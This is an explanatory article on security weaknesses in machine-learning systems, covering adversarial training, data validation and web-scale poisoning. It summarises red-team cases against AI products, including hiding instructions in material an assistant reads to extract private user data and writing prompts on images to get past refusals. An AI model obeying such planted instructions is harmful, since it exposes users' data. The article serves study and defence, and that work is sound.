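# Security vulnerabilities caused by weak development practice in machine-learning systems

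## How machine-learning systems are built and what maturity means

A machine-learning system is software that learns part of its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect data and run a training program on it to produce a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Spam filters, fraud detectors and chatbots all contain models, along with a lot of ordinary code that fetches data, feeds the model and acts on its answers. Any of these parts can contain a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to make the system break a security rule, such as one that bars malicious files from employees' inboxes.

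Two forms of attack exploit the learning itself. Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. If the attacker uses optimisation to find the change, which is usually slight, the altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning means tampering with training data or labels to change what the model learns.

Most research on these attacks concerns the model and its data rather than the system around them. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, sorted 52 papers on threats and found 30 about models, 15 about data and only 7 about whole systems. They argue that weaknesses can enter at any stage of development, through defects that developers introduce as well as through outside attackers. They report that the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, did not release a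 vulnerability note on a commercial machine-learning system until 2020.

### Nine stages, from requirements to monitoring

A system's development lifecycle is the series of stages it passes through. After interviewing 14 Microsoft staff and surveying 551 more, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) set out a widely used version in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*. It has nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. An invented example illustrates each stage. A company wants a program that sorts email attachments into harmless and malicious.

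During model requirements, the team decides what the model should do and which type of model suits the job. For a program that classifies attachments, the team settles on two possible answers and an accuracy target, say 99.9 per cent. Both choices matter to outsiders, although outsiders take no part in them. An encrypted archive that the program cannot open will still get one of the two answers. At 100,000 attachments a day, the target allows 100 errors and does not specify which files may be misclassified.

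The team collects its data from the company's mail archive and a public collection of malware. Anyone who can email the company or upload to the public collection can therefore place a file in the training data. Amershi and colleagues note that teams often train a partial model on an available generic dataset first, then use more specialised data to fit it to the task. A team that does this must also trust whoever compiled the generic dataset.

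Data cleaning removes inaccurate or noisy records. If the team writes a script that discards every file that fails to open properly, the script will also discard the deliberately malformed files that some attackers send, and the model will never be trained on them. An employee who can edit the script could cause the same gap in the training data on purpose.

Labelling assigns the correct answer to each record. Engineers, specialists or hired crowd workers may do it, and the attachment team might also count clicks on a "report as dangerous" button. Any of these people can make mistakes, and an attacker with a few accounts can deliberately report safe attachments or leave dangerous ones unreported.

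Feature engineering means choosing which properties of a file the model will use, such as its type, its size and whether it contains a macro (a small program inside a document). An attacker who guesses which properties these are can change them and leave the harmful part of the file alone. In some kinds of neural network, this stage merges with the next one, training, in which a program adjusts the model's numbers until its answers fit the labels. Training depends on outside libraries and sometimes on a model that somebody else has already trained, and anyone who can alter one of these dependencies can alter the trained model.

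In evaluation, the team measures the model on files kept out of training. If those files came from the same tampered archive, the model will score well on them because the test labels contain the attacker's false labels too. Deployment then puts the model on the mail server, where anyone who sends mail can supply an input. A sender who learns which attachments bounced can keep altering a file until it gets through. Monitoring means watching continuously for errors in real use. The team decides what to record and who reads the records, and an intruder who can delete them or disable recording can work undetected.

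In practice, teams return to earlier stages. Amershi and colleagues draw arrows from evaluation and monitoring back to every earlier stage, since a team that notices a change in its mail will collect new files and train again. Attackers can exploit these loops. If the company stores every unreported attachment as a harmless example, a malicious file that goes undetected in March becomes training data in April, which turns a successful evasion into poisoning. *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) places poisoning in the stages up to training and evasion in testing and deployment. That is a fair account of where each attack takes effect, although the loops allow evasion to lead to poisoning.

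### What sets learned behaviour apart from written code

If the company also wants to refuse attachments above 20 megabytes, a programmer writes that rule, and a tester sends a 21-megabyte file to check that the server refuses it. Nobody can write such a rule for malicious attachments. As Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), engineers turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without outside data. Ma and colleagues conclude that testers must therefore work with a statistical requirement, an expected level of accuracy, instead of the rules used for ordinary software. A tester can confirm that the model is 99.9 per cent accurate on last year's mail, but that figure is an average over files that nobody chose with the model in mind, so it is weak evidence of how the model will handle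 a file chosen by an attacker.

According to Amershi and colleagues, datasets also rarely come with an explicit schema, a description of what each column should contain and how its values should be distributed, and in fast-moving projects the format can change many times a day. Some Microsoft teams therefore tagged every dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it, and every model with the data used to train it. Security engineers call such a record provenance once others can verify it.

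Machine-learning systems also differ from conventional software in what a repair can affect. Sculley's group at Google first described the upkeep of these systems as technical debt, an existing metaphor for the later work created by developing software quickly, in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues). The group's fuller 2015 paper includes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a model has inputs x₁ to xₙ and is retrained after the distribution of x₁ changes, the weight it gives to each of the other n − 1 inputs may change as well. Adding or removing an input, or changing a training setting, can have the same effect.

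In the attachment classifier, x₁ might be file size. If an administrator switches on compression at the mail gateway, every file shrinks, and the classifier's answers change for harmless documents. Or the team might retrain the model on fresh mail but keep a threshold that someone set by hand two years earlier, which counts any score above 0.8 as malicious. The new model may distribute its scores differently, so the same threshold may let more malicious attachments through. Sculley and colleagues use a spam filter to make this point about fixed thresholds. They also warn of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owners knowing. If the payroll department's software relies on the attachment score, a malicious file that evades the classifier also gets past payroll's software, and the classifier's owners won't know to warn payroll.

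Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience at Google and did not measure how often these problems occur, and Amershi and colleagues surveyed a single company. Neither group set out to study attackers, so the security consequence is an inference, though a direct one. A team that finds a file its model misjudges must find more data, retrain the model, and check that the new model has not started to misjudge something else. Every repair is therefore slower than in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually correct the faulty line and rerun the old tests, and this gives teams a reason to put repairs off. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on adversarial examples so that it resists further ones of the same kind, changes the model but not the mail archive, the labelling or the records.

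### Mature organisations, mature processes and old models

To engineers, maturity is how far good development practices are defined, applied to every project, automated and checked, instead of depending on who is on the team. Amershi and colleagues measured it separately for each stage. Respondents rated six statements, from 1 to 5, about each of the two stages where they spent the most time: the team has goals for the stage, carries it out consistently, has documented it, has mostly automated it, measures how well it works, and keeps improving it. The average of the six ratings is the maturity index for that stage.

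The index correlated with respondents' ratings of how effective their team was at the same activity, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.76. These correlations support the index less than they appear to, because the same people gave both ratings and, as the researchers acknowledge, no objective baseline existed. Also, none of the six statements mentions an attacker. A team that retrains its classifier every night on unchecked user reports could score very well on consistency and automation, even though an attacker's poisoned reports would enter the training data within a day.

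Such a score describes a single process, and a team may have an excellent process for deployment but no real process for labelling. Organisational maturity is broader and describes whether such processes hold across all of a company's projects. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, worked with Swedish companies and public agencies and report that most organisations begin with isolated projects and slowly build the skills and routines to run many. They place organisations on Microsoft's five-level maturity scale. At the lowest level, organisations rely on manual scripts and do not track model performance.

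A model's age does not show how mature the process behind it is. An attachment classifier can run for six years in a company at the lowest maturity level, and if the engineer who trained it has left and the training data are gone, age has made it harder to defend. A model that went live last week may come from a very mature process. Data handling, where poisoning happens, also remains difficult for experienced people. In Amershi's survey, respondents at every level of experience ranked the availability, collection, cleaning and management of data as the top challenge, and the most experienced third raised it 60 per cent more often than the least experienced third. The researchers suspect that experienced people get the harder tasks.

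### The Security Development Lifecycle

The idea that a better development process leads to fewer vulnerabilities comes from ordinary software, where the usual model is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). The SDL traces back to July 2001, when a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) called Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* reports that a call at two in the morning woke Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's head of security response. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) attributes the incident to an error in a single line of code that ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold and an attacker can use the excess to take control.

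In December 2001 Michael Howard, co-author of a book on writing secure code, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates. Gates sent his company-wide memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002, as Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In February Microsoft took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training, according to eWeek's timeline. The practices that grew out of this effort became a regular part of development in 2004, according to Microsoft's history.

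*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) adds to each phase of development. A security adviser joins the product team at the requirements phase. During design, the team lists what the software must protect, who might attack it and how to stop them (threat modelling). During implementation, programmers follow coding standards, scan the source code with automatic tools and feed the program invalid inputs to see whether it fails. A concentrated round of review and testing follows, which includes code carried over from earlier versions. Two to six months before completion, a central security team independent of the product team conducts a final review.

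Microsoft's published figures show fewer vulnerabilities in newer versions of its products. Howard told Microsoft's press service that Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to get large parts of the SDL, had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. Over the first two and a half years, Microsoft counted 49 vulnerabilities, compared with 84 for the previous version, a fall of 42 per cent. Siva Kumar and colleagues, also at Microsoft, repeat reported falls of 45 per cent from Windows XP to Vista and 91 per cent from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

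These are before-and-after comparisons by the vendor, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look for them as well as on the code. Softpedia's *The Ultimate Reason to Upgrade to Vista* reported that Jeff Jones of Microsoft compared XP's flaws in 2002 with Vista's in 2007, but much besides the SDL had changed in those five years. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes an outside researcher, David Litchfield of NGS Software, who credited the SDL for SQL Server's low flaw count. But he dated the low count from 2002, before the full process was in place.

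Howard's slides on the site of ACSAC, a computer security conference, provide better evidence because they trace individual bugs to individual practices. Howard took 63 buffer-related bugs that affected older versions of Windows but not Vista, and credited the SDL with removing 82 per cent of them. Source-code annotations, which let tools check how functions use memory, exposed 27, and removing banned functions eliminated 26. The sample leaves out any bug that survived into Vista, so it cannot show what share of all bugs the SDL catches. It does show how engineers using the SDL learn that a construction is dangerous and then look for it everywhere.

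The SDL only partly carries over to machine learning. It applies unchanged to the large amount of ordinary code in a machine-learning system, but a model's weights contain no banned functions to search for. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues reviewed the SDL for machine learning and found gaps in areas ranging from coding guidance and automatic code analysis to logging, forensics and patching. Practices that do not depend on reading code, such as independent review before release and listing possible attackers early, transfer more easily. The percentages from Windows do not apply to machine learning, because nobody measured them on a system that learns.

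The table pairs the main gaps in development with the weakness that each one opens, using the stages of the attachment classifier.

| Development gap | Stage | Weakness it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the origin or content of training data and labels | Collection, cleaning, labelling | Poisoning by anyone who can supply files or labels |
| The deployed model accepts any input | Deployment | Malformed or altered files reach the model, which makes evasion easier |
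| The list of classes has no place for unfamiliar inputs | Model requirements | A new or unreadable kind of file gets a familiar label, perhaps "harmless" |
| Nobody retrains or replaces the model | Monitoring, training | Accuracy falls as mail changes, and old evasions keep working |
| Nobody updates libraries or verifies outside model files | Training, deployment | Attackers use published flaws, or hide code in a model file |
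| Nobody records inputs, outputs and changes | Monitoring | Attacks pass unnoticed, and investigators cannot reconstruct them |

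## What adversarial training protects against and what it leaves open

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against evasion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most successful defence against adversarial examples. It changes only the model, so it leaves most of the gaps in the table above open.

### A maximisation inside a minimisation

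Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is an input, such as an email attachment, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker adds a change δ of size ‖δ‖ to the input, and the training covers changes up to size ε. The model's output for the altered input is f(x + δ; θ), and the loss L grows as this output moves away from y. E is the average over the pairs of x and y that the team expects the model to encounter.

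The inner part of adversarial training finds, for each input, the permitted change that most increases the model's loss. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

The choice of norm, the rule for measuring ‖δ‖, depends on the kind of input. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may brighten or darken every pixel by up to 8 levels. For files, researchers can count the bytes that differ.

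Nobody can try every permitted change, so the training program searches for a harmful one. It usually follows the gradient, which shows how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each part of the input. Nasr and colleagues did this for Magika, a neural network that recognises file types and helps Gmail send each attachment to the right malware scanner. For every file in a batch, their program found the bytes that affected the loss most and replaced them one at a time, each with the value that raised it most, until it had changed 5, 10 or 15 bytes. It then added the altered file to the batch with the original's correct label and adjusted the weights to classify both files correctly.

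Researchers judge the result by comparing clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, with robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly after an attack. Without any defence, Magika had a clean accuracy of 99 per cent. But an attacker who had its weights and did not need the files to still open could fool it on 90 per cent of them by changing 5 bytes in each, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 10 per cent.

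Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on unmodified inputs to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90 per cent. The model resisted small changes better, but nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

Nasr and colleagues computed their altered files against the public version of Magika, not the model they were training, whereas the attacker in the formula responds to the current weights. A full version of the method might therefore have held up better against changes within the limit, but it would still have given no assurance against changes beyond that limit.

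### Assumptions behind the formula

The engineer chooses the limit ε, and attackers can ignore it. Image researchers have a reason to keep it small, since an altered image counts as an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label. Nasr and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for malware. A malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malicious if it runs, and nobody compares it with the original.

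The formula also treats the label y as correct. If an attacker has used false reports to get some malicious attachments labeled "harmless" in the training data, adversarial training teaches the model to classify those files, and every file within ε of them, as harmless, which in principle strengthens the poisoning.

Adversarial training also uses a fixed list of labels, so even a robust model must classify an unreadable encrypted archive as either harmless or malicious.

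Finally, f represents only the model. The formula leaves out the code that unpacks an attachment, the hand-set threshold and the underlying libraries, and an attacker who exploits any of these does not have to solve the inner maximisation.

### How testers and criminals get past deployed systems

These omissions would matter little if attackers mostly made small, optimised changes to inputs. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, were unusually well placed to find out whether attackers do this. Their team, most of it at Microsoft Research, included specialists in machine-learning theory, AI safety, large-scale reliability and systems security, and had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Members playing the attacker could know every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration, far more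 than most outsiders could learn.

Evtimov and colleagues concluded that defences built into models had not substantially improved security in practice, because real attackers do not keep to the assumptions behind them. For instance, most attackers of a camera-based system cannot edit individual pixels, but they can project a false stop sign on to a road, which makes a large change to the scene and produces a clear image of a sign. Evtimov and colleagues found such unsophisticated attacks more likely than optimised ones and just as hard to stop.

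Many of the vulnerabilities the team found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model let an invalid input through, the models after it processed data they had never been trained to handle. Making each model more accurate did not remove these errors. The team also reports that attackers seldom broke a system on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of it, and suggests cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs. They found it easier to put separate defences around a model than to retrain it.

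The study names no product and gives no count of vulnerabilities, so outsiders can't check how common each kind was. Its strength is that the testers had the model's weights and could have computed gradients, yet they still found many of the weak points elsewhere.

Criminals do not publish their methods, so evidence about them is more indirect. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for websites imitating others to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to judge by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training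 data.

The group examined a small subset of the remaining pages. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this subset as 100 potentially adversarial pages on which attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that such techniques are decades old.

The choice of pages favours this finding, because the detector had classified these pages with low confidence. It would have classified a well-optimised page as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients, but they do show that attackers can manage without them.

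A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother to compute adversarial examples. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries (trial submissions) as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and finished first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker paid by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method, although most research papers would rank it lower because they count queries but not working time. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 3 gave a cost in money.

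Tests of generative products, which write text or make images, lead to a similar conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic attack techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Calculating gradients takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not offer.

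In one operation, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers wrote their instructions on a picture. In another, testers combined several weaknesses, writing all their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, hid instructions in material the system would read, and then ran the resulting script to extract private user data. A third product, which processed video, contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially made video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

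Adversarial training would not have helped with the FFmpeg flaw. Its formula is also hard to state for a chatbot, because a prompt has no single correct answer y and no obvious perturbation limit ε. Red-teamers choose their own methods, so their results are evidence of which attacks work but only weak evidence of which attacks criminals try.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, a point Chen and Babar also make. Grosse also worked on a 2024 database of 32 AI security incidents, many of which the researchers traced to neglected standard practice. That is a small sample, and it can include only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. Successful optimised evasions might go unnoticed and so be missing from it.

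### When a robust model pays for itself

To decide whether to use adversarial training, a company needs to estimate how often attackers will attack and how much each success will cost, but it doesn't need to know exactly what they do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reduces this decision to a simple comparison between an ordinary model of accuracy A and a robust one of accuracy A − z, where z is the accuracy lost through robustness. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ.

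The ordinary model errs on a share 1 − A of normal inputs, and Raff and colleagues assume that it falls for every attack. The robust model errs on a share 1 − A + z of all inputs, attacks included. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and collecting the terms in z gives

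cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

and therefore

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

This is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. (The simplified equation that Raff and colleagues print lacks a factor z next to one cₙ, both in the 2023 preprint and in the peer-reviewed version of 2025, but their result for equal costs is correct.)

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the expression simplifies to z = Ap. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and receives one attack in every hundred inputs, z = 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, z rises to 0.095 / 1.09, or about 8.7 points, and the robust model breaks even at only 86.3 per cent accuracy. The table gives the result for other values, with A fixed at 0.95.

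| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 1 per cent | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

The same calculation applies to Magika, where training against 10-byte changes lowered clean accuracy by 2 percentage points. If a successful attack does as much harm as an error on a clean file, the training is worthwhile only when more than 2 per cent of files are attacks. If an attack does ten times as much harm, about one attack in 500 files is enough.

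Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, and the table shows how much this advice depends on two numbers they did not measure. They concede that ordinary errors and attacks are unlikely to cost the same. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court may compel repayment, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. To estimate p, they suggest auditing a random sample of predictions. If a team checks 3,000 predictions and finds no attack, it can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.1 per cent, provided its checkers can recognise an attack.

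The model overstates the benefit of robustness in one respect, because it treats attacks on the robust model as ordinary inputs. If nine attacks in ten exceed ε or use some other method, and succeed anyway, the robust model can prevent at most a tenth of the damage. With attacks ten times as damaging as ordinary errors, the acceptable loss of accuracy then falls from 8.7 points back to 0.95. The evidence on stretched logos and handwritten prompts therefore matters even to a company that suffers many attacks.

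Training costs weaken the case further. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and a company that retrains every quarter repeats that computation four times a year. Suppose a robust model loses half a point of accuracy and costs an extra 100,000 dollars a year in a system that makes 100,000 predictions a day, or about 0.27 cents per prediction. With A at 0.95, p at 0.01 and equal error costs, robustness saves money only if each error costs the company more than about 61 cents, which is easily true for a bank but probably not for a music recommender.

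A company can also reduce p without touching the model. Raff and colleagues suggest asking users to register with a credit card, adding handwritten rules, or replacing the model regularly so that an attack stops working soon after someone builds it. In one of their cases, a Chinese tax office used facial recognition to approve invoices. Criminals stole photographs, animated them with deepfakes (realistic fake video made with machine learning) and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have preferred fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. Adversarial training offers little here because the criminals used a convincing fake face and did not depend on a small distortion of one.

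### Systems in which the model is the weak point

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, whose adversaries include other states; for banks, where a successful attack pays well; and for companies that supply models to many customers. They also advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become the easiest option left as a company fixes its ordinary security flaws.

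Robust methods are most justified when attackers can study a copy of the model, because they stole it or because the company sells it. Raff and colleagues cite research in which, by their summary, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, while those with complete knowledge succeeded 100 per cent of the time. Researchers defeated Cylance, an antivirus product that ran on customers' own computers, by extracting a list it used to avoid false alarms and copying text from the list into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of robust methods, but consider them one of the few workable remedies in this situation.

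Gmail is a stronger counterexample, since Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked the production service with optimised adversarial examples. Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. Magika and other tools then identify its type and send it to a specialised scanner, so that a PDF goes to the PDF scanner. If Magika mistakes the PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines it. Attackers can therefore avoid the best scanner by fooling the much simpler model in front of it.

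Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its length. Nasr and colleagues searched files in seven common formats for bytes they could change without damaging the file. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90 per cent of cases. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

This last step was demonstrated only once, under favourable conditions. The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and they had to remove its file extension because Gmail would otherwise have sent it straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient might hesitate to open a file with no extension. Even so, the demonstration undermines any general claim that gradient-based attacks work only in the laboratory.

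Development practice also contributed to the weakness. Google had published Magika as open-source software and ran the same weights in Gmail, so anyone could develop an attack on their own copy. Magika's developers had openly stated that they had not designed it to resist adversarial examples, but Gmail came to depend on it for certain file types because it recognised them more accurately than older tools.

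Nasr and colleagues rejected adversarial training as the remedy because it reduced accuracy and because attackers could train their own copies the same way. They first tried retraining Magika and keeping the new weights private. Attacks developed on one substitute model then succeeded 35 per cent of the time with 10 changed bytes, down from 90 per cent. But attackers who trained several substitutes reversed most of that drop.

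Google adopted a remedy that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes, and an attacker without the key cannot build a close copy to practise on. Even with 512 substitute models, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20 per cent of cases. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, but further rounds would significantly reduce accuracy. It does not stop an attacker who obtains the private weights and the key, so Gmail's protection now depends partly on how well Google guards both.

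## Checking training data

Gmail's secret key protects Magika from people who send files, but it would not protect it from someone who had mislabelled its training files. The usual protection against bad training data is data validation, automated checks that the data have the expected origin, format, values and distribution. Engineers built these checks mainly to catch accidents, such as a broken script, and a small amount of deliberate poisoning can pass all of them.

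### From schema to alert

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Breck and colleagues at Google described a system that hundreds of the company's product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty was that machine-learning programs tend to keep running when their data are wrong. For example, if a script starts to record file sizes in kilobytes instead of bytes, the training program will still finish normally, and the team will get a worse model without an error message.

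The system starts with a batch of data that the team trusts. It infers a schema from each column's type, range of values and frequency of missing values. An engineer then corrects the schema by hand, because these statistics do not show what a column means, such as whether whole numbers are quantities or arbitrary codes for categories.

When a new batch arrives, the system computes the same statistics and compares them with the schema. For the attachment classifier, the schema might require every file to have a positive size, a type from a fixed list and a label. Google published the libraries through TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning project. TensorFlow's reference list of anomalies gives an exact condition for each one. For instance, if a column should contain only true or false, stored as 1 or 0, any value above 1 counts as an anomaly.

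The system also compares the new batch with an earlier one, because the mix of records can change even when every record is valid. If anything exceeds its limit, the system alerts a developer. According to TensorFlow (2018), the developer then either fixes the data or, if the change is natural, updates the schema. An attacker can benefit from a schema update, because once a busy developer has accepted an odd new value as natural, later batches that contain it will pass without an alert.

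For a column of categories, the system measures change by the largest difference in any one category's share:

d(p, q) = max over i of |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the old batch and qᵢ its share in the new one. Suppose last month's attachments were 50 per cent PDFs, 30 per cent Word documents and 20 per cent archives, and this month's are 42, 30 and 28 per cent. The differences are 0.08, 0 and 0.08, so the distance is 0.08, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05 and raises an alert. The threshold is easy to interpret because it means no category may gain or lose more than five percentage points.

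Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a collection of a million. Even if all 250 belong to one category and replace documents from others, that category's share rises by only 0.00025, which is 1/200 of the threshold. The share rises slightly less if the attacker adds the documents instead.

A threshold low enough to catch the 250 documents would raise alerts on most ordinary days, because the PDF share varies more between clean batches than the documents change it. If half of all attachments are PDFs and the team draws two random batches of a million, the difference between their PDF shares has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, nearly three times the attacker's effect.

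The comparison is more sensitive when the team runs it separately for each source. If all 250 documents came from a source that supplied 1,000, they could shift the shares within that source by as much as 0.25. An attacker who knows this will spread the documents over many sources.

### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known system to have learned from strangers' input with too little checking. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a research project on conversation. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to adapt its replies to each user.

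eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating racially charged remarks and then producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Tay was offline within 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

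It is unclear how much of this was poisoning. A chatbot that repeats a phrase on request has not learned anything, so only the offensive posts that Tay wrote without being told what to say suggest that users had changed its behaviour. These accounts do not explain how Tay's software used the messages it stored.

A schema check would have passed the messages, since each was valid text of the expected length. Microsoft would have needed either to delay training on each message until a person or a filter had checked it, or to limit how much any group of users could contribute.

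### Web pages that change after indexing

Tay's users could talk to it directly. Most attackers can't reach a company's training data so easily, but for years researchers assumed that attackers could. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated how an outsider would get poisoned data into a large public dataset.

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. A team that downloads an image in 2023 may get a different one from the one the maintainer saw at that address in 2021. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit such changes.

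The easiest way to exploit a dataset that lists images by web address is to buy expired domain names that hosted some of them. Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets and estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000.

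To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team answered every request with an error message.

Researchers tested the effect of poisoned images on a model of their own. They replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, in their private copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions alone because an attacker who buys a domain controls only the pictures. The trained model then misclassified the targeted image as the attacker intended in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter mark a chosen image as obscene, and more than 90 per cent of attempts succeeded.

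Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out this attack by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images. In one dataset they found a single match, a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they inspected only a sample of the domains with altered images. The attack was cheap and feasible in 2023, but no one had evidence that it had been used.

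### Integrity hashes and delayed snapshots

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture when indexing it and publishes the hash with the picture's address. Anyone who later downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the file if the two hashes differ. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

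Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still worked, but only 1.1 million pictures matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. A strict check would have thrown away 62 per cent of the pictures still online, probably none of them poisoned. More tolerant hashes, which ignore small changes to a picture, would keep these images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes this check too.

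Publishing hashes helps only if the software that downloads the pictures checks them. Two older face datasets in the study had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

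A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since indexing. If the picture was already poisoned by then, or if someone has tampered with the list, the check will pass. Carlini and colleagues suggest logging the lists publicly so that a maintainer cannot give different versions to different people unnoticed. For general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with, they suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many sites.

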